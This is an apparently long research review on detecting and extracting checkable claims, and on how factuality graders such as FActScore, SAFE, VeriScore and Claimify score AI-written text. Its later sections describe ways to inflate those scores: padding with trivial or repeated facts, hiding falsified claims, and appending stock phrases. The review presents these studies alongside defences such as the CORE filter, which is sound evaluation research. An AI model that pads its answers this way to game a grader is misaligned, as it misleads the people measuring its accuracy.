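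The data made the task somewhat easier than it would be on real television. The researchers kept a sentence only if at least three volunteers had labelled it and more than half of them agreed, which removed 1,527 of the 6,304 sentences. The 0.83 figure therefore leaves out sentences on which volunteers were evenly split, where a newsroom might most want help. The researchers then added 794 sentences from Full Fact's database, nearly all of them claims.

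Results were much worse when the classifier had to name the category. F1 was 0.79 for quantities but 0.50 for personal experience, 0.37 for predictions, 0.21 for correlation or causation and 0.07 for laws. It recognised only 27% of the predictions. This was partly because examples were scarce. The data held 403 quantities but only 181 predictions and 124 personal experiences. In 2014, Park and Cardie had already reached an F1 of 0.70 on personal experience, with 900 training examples and a program that used past tense and the word "I" as clues. An old-fashioned classifier can therefore detect personal experience. Some of the errors would also not matter in the two-way task, because a prediction mistaken for a quantity is still labelled "claim".

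Full Fact built the classifier into Live, a tool that shows fact-checkers a running transcript of a programme with detected claims in bold. Fact-checkers could mark claims that interested them in yellow. In four live sessions, every claim they marked was also in bold, which Konstantinovskiy and colleagues take as evidence of high recall. This evidence covers only the claims that interested fact-checkers, because nobody marked the others. The bold type may also have drawn their attention to the sentences they marked. Precision was even harder to measure, since an unmarked bold sentence could be a false alarm or a genuine claim that didn't interest them that day.

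The tool saved time. One fact-checker no longer reread whole transcripts when deciding what to write about, and some colleagues began skimming programmes outside their subjects. Full Fact still assigned people to watch the entire programme or read the full transcript, so it evidently didn't rely on the classifier to catch everything.

### Mixed sentences, memories and promises

A sentence's tone is a poor guide to whether it contains a checkable claim. Hassan and colleagues tested an existing program that separates subjective from objective sentences, and it labeled 574 of 731 non-factual debate sentences objective. Ni and colleagues therefore ignore tone and ask whether a sentence explicitly presents a verifiable fact, even if opinion surrounds it. When the governor of Alaska thanks "my wife of 34 years, First Lady Rose Dunleavy", he is expressing gratitude, but a checker can still confirm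 her name and how long they have been married. "The pizza is delicious" doesn't qualify, because although the speaker may assume that pizza is food, the sentence doesn't state it.

Some opinions can also be read as factual claims. "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" may express admiration, or it may assert a standing that rankings and surveys could confirm. Ni and colleagues count it as verifiable because a checker could consult those sources. The checker would still have to choose a ranking and decide how many universities can be "one of the best". Ni and colleagues treat "Birmingham is small" as an opinion because it gives no standard for size, but consider it checkable if the speaker specifies population and compares the city with London.

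Park and Cardie are more lenient about missing standards. They count "food allergies are rare" as verifiable because the share of the population is clearly the relevant measure, even though people may disagree about how low it has to be. Their more exact version says food allergies affect less than 20% of the population. One person in six would meet that threshold, but many people wouldn't call something that common rare, so a checker could have the right statistic and still not know what verdict to give.

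Ni and colleagues let their labellers answer "maybe". To settle those cases, they asked in a single follow-up question whether the statement "needs fact-checking of any degree" and whether it leaned towards checkable fact or subjective opinion. The first part makes importance a criterion again. A labeller could reasonably think that a vague but harmless fact leans towards being checkable but doesn't need checking.

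Claims about personal experience raise a different problem, because the proof may be private. In Park and Cardie's data, 1,267 propositions were about checkable experiences, nearly as many as the 1,357 checkable claims about other matters. Park and Cardie expect a commenter who cites a statistic to supply evidence, but they treat evidence for an experience as optional. Government agencies want such accounts even without proof, since passengers and borrowers know things that officials don't. Park and Cardie say that even an invented experience can be valuable to an agency if it is realistic. That may be true when an agency is looking for problems a rule should cover, but a grader measuring accuracy can't give a claim credit for being realistic.

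Discarding personal experiences can remove most of the support for an argument. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) applied the same classes to online debates and found that 61% of the premises about "redshirting", or starting a child at school a year late, were checkable experiences. Full Fact's scheme would have classed these as personal experience, and none of them would have counted as claims under its second conversion.

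The schemes differ even more on promises. ClaimBuster's training material labels "I'm simply not going to do that" non-factual because the speaker is talking about future plans. Ni and colleagues accept pledges and predictions if they are specific, but apply that condition generously. They judge "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" verifiable, although it doesn't say which roads or by when, so a governor could claim to have kept the promise after repairing one road in eight years.

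| Scheme | Speaker's own experience | Promise or prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Arslan and colleagues | factual, often unimportant | promises are non-factual |
| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, second conversion | not a claim | claim |
| Park and Cardie | checkable, with evidence optional | usually not checkable |
| Ni and colleagues | checkable if specific | checkable if specific |

A measure of agreement can't detect these differences, because it compares people who follow the same instructions. Two teams with different instructions could each have perfect internal agreement (an alpha of 1) and still give opposite labels to every promise in a speech.

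### How practice and selection raise agreement

In the labelling study for Claimify, the extraction program built by Metropolitansky and Larson, agreement between labellers (alpha) rose from 0.44 to 0.72 with practice. The study used BingCheck, which contains 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, split into 6,490 sentences. One of the two researchers and two colleagues labelled nine answers, discussed their disagreements, and then did the same with nine more, reaching an alpha of 0.54 in that second round. For the final round, they divided up the remaining 378 answers so that two people independently labelled each one.

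The labellers also recorded their confidence. In the final round, both were confident about 82% of the sentences, and alpha for those was 0.86, so most of the disagreement was probably about the other 18%. A grader could give doubtful sentences less weight, or report its score both with and without them.

Some of the improvement probably came from conventions that the three labellers worked out in discussion. Their written guidelines are detailed, and exclude, for instance, general advice, speculation and most sentences that only introduce a list. But a newcomer who had only the guidelines might start nearer 0.44 than 0.72. Where labellers disagreed in the final round, the researcher's own label prevailed or the researcher decided between the other two, so the reference labels for those sentences record one person's reading. The guidelines also exclude statements such as "The search results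 did not find any indication of X", which is debatable because such a statement could be checked against a log of the search.

ClaimBuster's developers got consistent labels mainly by choosing whose labels to trust. Of the 405 participants, 101 met the quality standard. Everyone first worked through 40 training sentences with explanations from experts. About one in ten later sentences was a hidden test whose label three experts had agreed on, and participants' pay depended partly on matching those labels. The 101 mislabelled only 5% of the hidden tests, but this result is partly circular because they qualified by matching the experts.

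Arslan and colleagues also report that 99% of the sentences met their condition for a settled label. The condition was easy to meet, since a sentence needed only two or more matching labels from qualified people, provided those labels formed a majority. Three people choosing among the three classes at random would satisfy it 78% of the time. Skipping may be a better sign of difficulty, since labellers could pass over any sentence they weren't sure about. For 21% of the sentences, at least one qualified labeller did so. One sentence, in which a candidate said that Ross Perot "took the first shot at the press", received 15 labels before it was recorded as non-factual.

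Training and selection can't remove disagreement that comes from the sentences themselves. Ni and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, judge each sentence of their test speeches in several ways. The two human experts agreed more on sentences where the model's answers all matched (kappa 0.74) than on those where its answers conflicted (0.63). The experts hadn't seen the model's output, so they and the model were probably reacting to the same vagueness in the wording.

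### Hedges, quantities and the boundaries of a claim

A yes-or-no label doesn't show what makes a sentence hard to check. Goldin and colleagues developed a more detailed scheme for the Knesset and applied it to 4,987 Hebrew sentences. They adopt Full Fact's claim types and add separate labels for features including the speaker's confidence, the time referred to, hedges and quantities. They class quantities as accurate, estimated or obscure. They label the number in "In May of this year we had 43 outbreak cases" as accurate, and the "hundreds and thousands" of retired people in another speech as estimated. In a sentence about "a grant of up to NIS 4,000" (shekels), they mark "up to" as a hedge. Because of the hedge, a grant of 5,000 shekels would prove the speaker wrong but a grant of 2,000 wouldn't.

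Labels like these could help a grader reward informative claims, for example by giving more credit for "43" than for "hundreds". People can apply some of them fairly consistently. One test began with 100 sentences, but the researchers set 35 aside because the three linguists didn't agree on which claims they contained. On the remaining 65, all three linguists gave identical labels for every feature of time in 92% of cases, for every feature of quantity in 68%, and for every feature of the speaker's stance, which includes confidence, in only 35%. The comparison was strict, because even a one-character difference in a marked phrase counted as a disagreement.

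The scheme's overall label, "worth checking", is less clear than its details. When Goldin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to apply it, they defined "worth checking" as open to verification, and "not worth checking" as covering obvious truths, opinions and claims that are unverifiable or unimportant. Yet one of their examples of a sentence worth checking was that the budget is "the best way for a government to express its vision", which is an opinion. GPT-4 matched the majority of the linguists on 61% of 56 sentences, and a smaller Hebrew model trained on the project's labels matched them on 79%. Training on thousands of labels may have taught the smaller model patterns in the linguists' judgments that were missing from the instructions.

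Deciding where a claim starts and stops is often harder than deciding whether a sentence contains one. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three people labelling 60 sentences from scholarly papers reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether each contained a claim. When labellers broke the claims into parts, alpha was about 0.65 for the things a claim relates and 0.46 for the relation between them. In *ClaimPT* (2026), people marked claims in Portuguese news articles, and their agreement, measured by how far the marked passages overlapped, was an F1 of only 0.50.

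People seem to agree more when they start from a shared list of claims. In *VISTA* (2025), a study of factual accuracy in dialogue, people edited claims that a program had extracted, and their final lists matched with an average F1 of 0.86. Some of that agreement may come from the program, because people who leave the same suggestion unchanged automatically agree.

### What agreement proves about a definition

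Unless people agree closely on the labels, a program's score depends heavily on whose labels the researchers used. But agreement coefficients from different studies aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how common claims are in the text. In the speeches that Ni and colleagues used for testing, 64% of the sentences were claims, so two labels drawn at random would differ 46% of the time. A kappa of 0.69 therefore means that the experts disagreed on about 14% of the sentences. In Full Fact's television data, only 17% of the sentences with a majority label were claims, so random labels would differ 28% of the time, and the same 14% disagreement would give a coefficient of about 0.49. The difference between the experts' 0.69 and Full Fact's 0.53 therefore overstates the difference in how often people agreed.

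Labellers who agree with each other may also mean something different by "verifiable" than another group does. The labellers for *VISTA* reached a consensus that differed from the original labels of existing datasets in 26.4% of dialogue turns. In most of these cases, they changed "verifiable" to "unverifiable". Of the 52 turns they changed in this way, 18 were mainly opinions or expressions of uncertainty, but 34 contained factual claims that the evidence failed to support or contradicted. A claim that evidence contradicts is checkable by any ordinary definition, so the labellers were using "unverifiable" for claims that had failed a check as well as for statements that couldn't be checked.

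A stronger test of a definition would be to give the claims it accepts to several fact-checkers and see whether they reach the same verdicts. *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, offers some evidence that they may not, since its expert evaluators reached an alpha of only 0.39 when they judged whether claims were supported. One example was the claim that, as of 11 May 2026, "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Most labellers would probably accept this as checkable because it names an institution and a date and refers to a countable group. But the experts could still disagree about whether the evidence covered enough countries to justify "most", and the claim doesn't specify how critical a government must be to count. Asking labellers to write down what evidence would prove a claim false, as well as whether it is checkable, would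 expose such gaps before grading begins.

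## How well automated systems extract checkable claims

People who disagree about whether a sentence is checkable can discuss it, but a program that grades thousands of AI-written answers can only follow its instructions. The first widely used programs treated every statement as checkable. Newer ones extract the checkable claims first, but they may miss some.

### Programs that extract everything

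FActScore (2023) measures the accuracy of AI-written biographies. It splits a biography into sentences and uses a language model to break each one into independent facts. The score is the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. The instructions don't tell the model to leave out opinions, but this does little harm in biographies, which, as Song and colleagues observe, mostly introduce people and events.

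SAFE, from 2024, extends this method to other topics and searches Google. It reuses FActScore's extraction instructions almost unchanged and adds two steps. The first replaces vague references, which FActScore leaves alone. For example, FActScore extracts "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, and a checker who sees only that claim doesn't know whose credits to look up. The second step removes claims judged not relevant enough to check. It can keep opinions, since an opinion can be relevant, and Song and colleagues found that it also removed some checkable claims.

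SAFE extracts six claims from the beetroot answer, including the "superhero cape" and the "special helper", while VeriScore extracts only the other four. One of those four is wrong, because the answer calls betacyanins a type of anthocyanin when they belong to a separate group of pigments called betalains. If a search confirms the other three, factual precision is 3/4 on VeriScore's list and 3/6 on SAFE's. Two of SAFE's three failures are playful descriptions that no search could confirm, which makes the real error harder to spot.

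SAFE also extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" from other texts. It split one description of Longwood House, Napoleon's home on St Helena, into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

### VeriScore's narrower definition

Under VeriScore's instructions, a checkable claim should describe "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as a time or place, and be verifiable against a reliable outside source such as Wikipedia. The modifiers tend to make VeriScore's claims longer than FActScore's. Song and colleagues found that VeriScore's claims from simple explanations averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies.

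Longer claims are harder to confirm. One example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory solidified the reputation. Keeping the claim whole preserves that link, but a few search results are unlikely to prove it, so the claim will probably count as unsupported. Song and colleagues call their definition a working one, partly because they can't say whether a sentence like this describes one state or several events and states.

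VeriScore extracts claims using a sliding window. The model receives one marked sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the user's question if there is one. This context lets the model replace "she" with a name while extracting the claim, without a separate rewriting step. A name that last appeared four sentences earlier may be outside the window. For long paragraphs that don't answer a question, Song and colleagues reduce this problem by always including the paragraph's first sentence.

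Three raters compared the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from each of 120 texts, and they preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of the 360 judgments. But their instructions were to prefer the list with more checkable and less uncheckable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce and SAFE isn't. Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance check, to save time and money, and the full program might have removed some of the unwanted claims. The comparison also doesn't show how much both lists missed.

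The number of checkable claims VeriScore extracts depends on the kind of text. It found 2.31 per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books, 2.08 in its biographies, 1.71 in its simple explanations and 0.03 in its fiction. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a typical one produced about one claim. The figures for books and biographies show that the near-zero result for fiction isn't due to VeriScore extracting very little from any text.

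### One sentence through Claimify

VeriScore extracts claims with a single model request, while Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify uses separate requests for selection, disambiguation and decomposition. In one example from Claimify's instructions, a user asks for the history of an invented company, TurboCorp. The answer says that John Smith, an early employee, moved into management in 2010, and continues, "At the time, he led the company's operations and finance teams." If the writer had added "which shows how gifted he was", that clause would be an opinion rather than a checkable claim.

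In the selection stage, the model should cut the remark about Smith's gifts and keep the rest. It doesn't need to identify "he" yet, because it is instructed to assume that a checker can. Claimify gives the model up to five sentences of context on either side and queries it three times. The sentence moves to the next stage only if the model finds something checkable in it at least two of the three times.

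In the disambiguation step, the model checks whether a group of readers, given the question and the preceding sentences, would agree on what each unclear word or phrase means. Here they would probably agree that "at the time" means 2010, "he" is John Smith and "the company" is TurboCorp, so the model rewrites the sentence as "In 2010, John Smith led TurboCorp's operations and finance teams."

Decomposition splits the statement that Smith led the operations and finance teams in 2010 into two claims, one for each team. If he led only finance, a grader can accept the finance claim and reject the other. Claimify can also put details that the model inferred from the context in brackets, which warns the checker that they are less reliable than the rest of the claim.

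Selection involves the most judgment. Claimify dropped, as too general, a sentence saying that many archaeological discoveries this century had changed our understanding of history. It kept one saying that Islamic calligraphy developed various styles over time and across regions. The first sentence introduced a list of discoveries, which partly explains the difference, but a historian could support either sentence with examples.

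### Counting the elements of a sentence

A test that scores whole sentences can rate two programs equally even when they extract different claims. For example, from the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes," one program might extract the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, while another extracts the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. The test gives them the same score because both identify the sentence as containing something checkable.

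Metropolitansky and Larson therefore also score "elements", the separate pieces of information in a sentence. The sentence about the flag has three: the flag is iconic, it has 50 stars, and it has 13 stripes. Only the two numbers are checkable. The first program includes the uncheckable element and omits both numbers, so it gets all three wrong, while the second gets all three right. An uncheckable element counts against a program only if a claim states it outright. For example, a claim that survival rates tripled after a drug's approval may suggest that modern medicine is powerful without stating it.

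They used both measures to compare Claimify with other programs on the 396 chatbot answers in BingCheck. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. DnD, one of the other programs, splits sentences and adds missing context in a single step. Macro F1 averages two F1 scores, one for checkable elements and one for uncheckable ones, so a program can't do well by extracting everything.

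| Program | Sentences classified correctly | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements left out | Element-level macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 91.8% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 83.7 |
| VeriScore | 79.0% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 62.5 |
| SAFE | 65.0% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 57.3 |
| DnD | 63.7% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 56.2 |

SAFE and DnD extracted something from almost every sentence. According to the human labels, about 63% of the sentences contained a checkable claim, so a program that labeled every sentence checkable would have been right about 63% of the time. VeriScore left out nearly all the uncheckable elements but also missed 44% of the checkable ones. If the missed elements are as accurate as the extracted ones, factual precision will still be about right. But if VeriScore tends to miss complicated statements, and those are more often false, it will make a text look more accurate than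 it is.

Selection accounts for much of Claimify's result. Without that stage, its macro F1 fell from 83.7 to 54.4, below all three competing systems. When selection could only drop sentences, not trim them, the score was 74.7. With selection intact but disambiguation removed, it was 75.9.

Claimify's lead in the table is less secure than it looks. Metropolitansky and Larson tested their own system on one dataset, with labels that one of them had helped to make. The labellers' guidelines and Claimify's selection instructions also share many rules and examples. Both use "Technological progress should be inclusive" as an example of a sentence with nothing to check, and both exclude statements that information is missing. The rival programs followed their own definitions, so they could lose points where those definitions differed from the labellers' rules, even if the rules were debatable. Labels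 from people unconnected to Claimify would make the test fairer.

The choice of language model also affects the results. Claimify and VeriScore had nearly the same macro F1 scores with Mistral Large (74.9 and 74.8) and with DeepSeek-V3 (76.7 and 76.6). VeriScore scored 12 to 14 points higher with these models than with GPT-4o, so its low recall in the table partly reflects how GPT-4o responded to VeriScore's instructions. With Mistral Large, however, only 80.2% of VeriScore's claims followed from the source text, compared with 95.4% of Claimify's.

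### Testing for missing context

An extracted claim should keep its meaning when someone reads it alone. Researchers have usually tested this by asking people whether the claim contains enough context, but Metropolitansky and Larson argue that these judgments are unreliable. For example, the claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete, but only the US Supreme Court fits the description.

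Other claims look complete but aren't, like the one about John Smith's support for government regulations, which left out that he was discussing electric vehicles. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, a model writes the fullest version of each claim that the question and the surrounding text allow. A program then searches for evidence on the short and full versions separately and judges each one. The short claim fails the test if the two verdicts differ, or if both versions are supported but the evidence for the short one doesn't support the full one. For instance, the full claim might be that Stephen Miller has been described as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the extracted claim is only "Miller has been described as an architect", a search could confirm it with a page about a building architect named John Miller.

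The programs differed little on this test. With Bing as the search engine, 80.5% of claims passed for Claimify, 79.3% for VeriScore, 78.7% for SAFE and 78.6% for DnD. For all four programs, restoring the context changed the verdict on about one claim in eight.

Some of those changes come from the grader rather than the extractor. If the full version of a claim is true, the short version must be too, but in 4% to 6% of cases the grader accepted the full version and rejected the short one. It must have found different evidence for the two or judged them inconsistently. The test therefore measures the extractor and grader together, which makes it useful for predicting a text's final score but less useful for choosing an extractor.

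### Ambiguous sentences and missing dates

Claimify discards sentences it finds ambiguous, so a grader never sees them. It would discard "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B," for example, because the sentence could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. Claimify discarded 2.4% of sentences for this reason with DeepSeek-V3, 3.2% with GPT-4o and 5.4% with Mistral Large.

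Metropolitansky and Larson also left the discarded sentences out when they measured coverage, but this probably made little difference to the overall comparison. There were about 200 of them with GPT-4o, and even if Claimify had been wrong to discard every one, its sentence accuracy would still have been about 89%.

The loss can be serious within a single answer. The main example in Microsoft's 2025 blog post about Claimify includes a sentence on floods in the Libyan city of Derna. It says the UN found that contaminated water had made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify couldn't determine whether the UN or the writer had drawn the lesson about water management, so it discarded the whole sentence. But on either reading, the UN found the link between the water and the illness, so a program could safely have extracted that claim.

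The next sentence in the example says that countries like Afghanistan and Sudan have faced challenges similar to Libya's. Claimify extracted six claims from this, including one that Sudan had experienced challenges related to contaminated water, which the sentence doesn't say. The final list included this doubtful claim but left out the illness in Derna.

Claimify can discard a sentence that says "next year" without a clear starting point, yet keep one that gives no time at all, such as "The unemployment rate decreased in California." Its instructions distinguish vagueness from ambiguity, so it looks for phrases with several possible meanings and may find none in the California sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge the problem but argue that discarding every undated sentence would make extraction much less useful, since many texts contain no dates. A checker given the California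 claim could still easily find one period that proves it and another that disproves it.

A grader can reduce the problem by passing any date information it has to the extractor. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that answer financial questions, the extractor reads the time information in the user's query. It must also keep any period, unit or currency that the answer attaches to a number.

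### How splitting changes the score

Metropolitansky and Larson don't score programs on how finely they split claims, because splitting has no natural stopping point. Their example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", contains one claim about each state, but a program could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

The method used to split a text into claims affects the text's grade. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models in seven ways and calculated FActScores for each method. Six methods gave a language model different prompts or examples, and their average scores ranged from 33.0% to 35.3%. The seventh, which used a grammatical parser to pick out phrases and a language model to turn them into sentences, averaged 24.1%.

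Only 86% of the parser's claims followed from the original sentences. It turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The parser also changed the model rankings. GPT-4's biographies ranked first under all six prompted methods but third under the parser, behind those of ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

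Among the prompted methods, the number of claims varied far more than the score. One produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another 43.5, yet both gave an average FActScore of 33.0%. Precision seems fairly stable as long as the claims are faithful to the text. But the number of supported claims changes with the method, so the recall part of F1@K could change a lot unless the grader also adjusts K.

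Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that yields the most claims supported by the original sentence. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a program could raise this count by repeating the same fact in different words. Huang's alternative includes a measure of variety. It puts two claims in the same group if either one implies the other, and calculates

−Σ P log P

where P is the share of claims in each group. The four Longwood House claims would form a single group, because the most detailed one implies the rest, and the result would be 0. Four unrelated claims would give log 4, or about 1.39.

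This measure doesn't depend on whether a claim is checkable, so the superhero cape would count as a separate claim and raise the score. Huang also measures completeness, which rewards a program for keeping everything in the original text, including opinions. In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) similarly require the extracted claims to cover all the information in an answer. They call a claim "verifiable" if the documents the AI system retrieved support it, so a true and easily checked claim counts as unverifiable when those documents don't mention it. Metropolitansky and Larson's coverage differs from both kinds of completeness because it penalizes a program for including uncheckable content.

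Extraction can also make a text look more or less accurate than it is. A sentence in Microsoft's post says that cars and trucks are together the largest source of greenhouse gases from transport. If a program splits it into one claim about cars and another about trucks, it attributes two statements to the writer that the sentence doesn't make. A text can instead look more accurate than it is if a model silently corrects a mistake while extracting it. Huang gives the example of a biography with the wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor writes down the right date, the biography gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

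To prevent such corrections, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the model to copy claims exactly, even if they are implausible or contradict each other. The method extracts at most ten claims from an answer. In Song and colleagues' tests, the median biography contained 26 checkable claims, so a limit of ten would leave most of them unchecked.

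Despite these problems, splitting text into claims helps graders find errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) looked for errors without outside evidence by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how consistently the other answers supported each part of the first. Scoring separate claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences, presumably because a sentence can combine a fact that appears in every answer with an invented one.

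### Telling fact from opinion

Some programs only classify sentences by whether they contain a checkable claim, without extracting the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson tested Factcheck-GPT and the method from Ni and colleagues' *AFaCTA* on the BingCheck answers. Both classified about 82% of the sentences correctly. They found at least 94% of the sentences with a checkable claim, but the *AFaCTA* method also accepted 40% of those without one, and Factcheck-GPT accepted 44%.

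Lack of context may explain some of these errors. Factcheck-GPT receives each sentence alone, and AFaCTA receives each sentence with the one before and the one after. The labellers' guidelines exclude most sentences that only introduce a list, and a program can't apply that rule without the text that follows.

A model can be good at recognising opinionated language and still be poor at identifying checkable claims. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to label 61,514 claims as fact or opinion. They reviewed 50 of the labels and agreed with 48. Because the sample was so small, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 13%.

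Saju and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to filter claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, removing any that didn't contain enough information for someone to assess their truth. GPT-3.5 Turbo still labelled 60% of the remaining claims as opinions. This can happen because the labels describe how a speaker presents a claim, and a claim that begins "I believe" can still be checkable. A grader that discarded claims labelled as opinions would lose about 37,000 that fact-checkers had thought they could check.

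### Newer extractors and long reports

Papers from 2026 still give extractors conflicting instructions. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when language models should use outside tools, defines a claim as any assertion that could be true or false and tells the extractor to "prefer recall over precision". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, has stricter rules that resemble Claimify's. A claim must be specific, follow from the text and make sense alone, and the model skips any statement whose ambiguity the text doesn't resolve. *AgenticFinBench* excludes predictions. Larkfield's promise to sell at least 50,000 lamps in 2027 would therefore count as a claim in *To Call or Not to Call* but not in *AgenticFinBench*.

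Newer models can find many more of the claims on a reference list, but they cost more to run. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking statements in peer reviews of scientific papers, GPT-5-mini reached an extraction F1 of 0.915 and o4-mini reached 0.895. Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, reached 0.707. Its precision was 0.889, which implies that it found about 59% of the claims on the list. *Peerify* used Qwen3-4B anyway, because extraction takes so many requests that the cost and usage limits of the larger models became a problem.

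Claims are harder to extract from long AI-written research reports because the context a claim needs may be many pages away. *Nomad* (2026), a paper on a system for autonomous exploration, gives its extractor one section at a time and asks for the full sentence containing each claim. A sentence that begins "This method" can therefore reach the checker without the method's name. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how AI research agents revise their reports, the extractor sees the whole report with one section highlighted. It must add any context a claim needs and list the sources the report cites for it.

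A model that reads the whole report should be better able to interpret a term defined ten pages earlier. Claimify would miss that definition because it usually uses only the five preceding sentences as context. But a model may not follow even clear instructions over dozens of pages, and the BingCheck answers averaged only about 16 sentences. To test extraction on long reports, researchers could have people list the checkable claims in sections from the beginning, middle and end, then count how many each program finds.

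## What graders do with trivial, repeated and hedged text

An extractor can faithfully list every claim in a text and still give the grader many trivial ones. Researchers test how graders respond to such text by keeping the grader the same and changing only the writing. They have tried obvious facts, repeated facts, empty phrases and expressions of doubt.

### Models that write only the obvious

Jiang and colleagues trained language models to write like their "Biden is a human" example. They first wrote short biographies of five people in two styles. One style stated only obvious facts, and the other repeated easy facts and listed several alternatives wherever the writer was unsure. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, then wrote many more in each style. The researchers trained copies of Mistral and of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to imitate them. Because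 this training didn't use a grader's scores, the experiment shows how much padding can raise a score, but not whether models trained on those scores would learn to pad.

The table gives the biographies' average FActScores, with and without CORE, the filter that Jiang and colleagues propose.

| Biographies | Without CORE | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
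| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's obvious facts score 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, although a reader would learn almost nothing from the obvious facts. Repetition is harder for a weak model, probably because it has to generate a correct fact before it can repeat it.

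Padding can also hide errors. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened with CORE.

### How CORE chooses claims

CORE selects which of the extracted claims go to the checker. It first compares the claims in pairs, using a program that recognises entailment. If one claim entails the other, CORE may keep only one of them.

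It then weights each claim by how surprising it is. A person or a language model writes a list of statements that are true of nearly anyone, such as "Biden is a person" and "Biden exists". Another program estimates p(c | h), the probability that claim c is true given a statement h from the list. The weight is

w(c) = the smallest value of −log p(c | h) for any h on the list

With natural logarithms, an almost certain claim has a weight near 0, and a claim with a 1% chance of being true has a weight of about 4.6. CORE excludes any claim that the list already implies.

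Finally, CORE picks the claims that have the largest total weight without any claim entailing another. A minimum share of the chosen claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, which limits the effect of extraction errors. The score is the share of chosen claims that the checker marks as supported.

Suppose a biography says ten times that Biden is a human, and once each that he was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania, that he was born in Pennsylvania, and that he won the presidency in 2016. Only the last claim is false, so plain precision is 12/13, or 92%. CORE removes all ten copies of the first claim, nine because they are repeats and the tenth because "Biden is a person" implies it. It can keep only one of the birthplace claims, since the first entails the second. If their probabilities are 0.1% and 2%, their weights are 6.9 and 3.9, so CORE keeps Scranton. The checker then receives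 one true claim and one false one, and the score is 50%. If the biography had contained only the ten copies, it would have had no claims left to earn credit.

The weights also stop a writer from raising the score by listing alternatives. "The coin lands heads and tails" is impossible, but if an extractor splits it into "heads" and "tails", one of the two claims is guaranteed to be true. Each half has a weight of 0.69. If the list also includes the whole statement, that statement weighs far more than both halves together, so CORE keeps it and the score is 0.

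Jiang and colleagues tested CORE in six combinations of four subjects and three graders. With CORE, Mistral's ordinary text scored higher than the trivial and repetitive text in all six. CORE also lowered some scores for ordinary text. With SAFE as the grader, the score for Mistral's answers to medical questions fell from 83% to 71%, perhaps because some of their accuracy had come from obvious claims.

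CORE still measures only precision, so a biography with one surprising true claim scores 100%. It also counts "Biden was president" as informative, because the claim is surprising if you know only that he is a person, although a reader who asks for his biography almost certainly knows it already.

### Phrases with no content

Some graders give credit even to text that makes no claim about the subject. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six programs that score how well a source document supports a summary. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and settled on the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried "The summary entails information in the document", a sentence that only asserts the summary's accuracy.

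Submitting these phrases in place of the real summaries raised scores from four of the six programs by more than 0.2. Adding a phrase to the end of a real summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one example, chosen for its large increase, the score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4's British release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. The increases were often larger than the difference in scores between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and much smaller models. A developer could therefore gain more in a ranking by adding a stock phrase than by switching to a better model.

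Ramprasad and Wallace answer the objection that nobody designed these programs for such strange input by saying that developers usually present them as suitable for any document and summary. Their answer is good if a program's scores decide a ranking, since competitors then have a reason to look for strange input that raises their scores. But the researchers chose one of their phrases by searching for what high-scoring summaries had in common, so the results are little help in estimating how often ordinary summaries benefit by accident.

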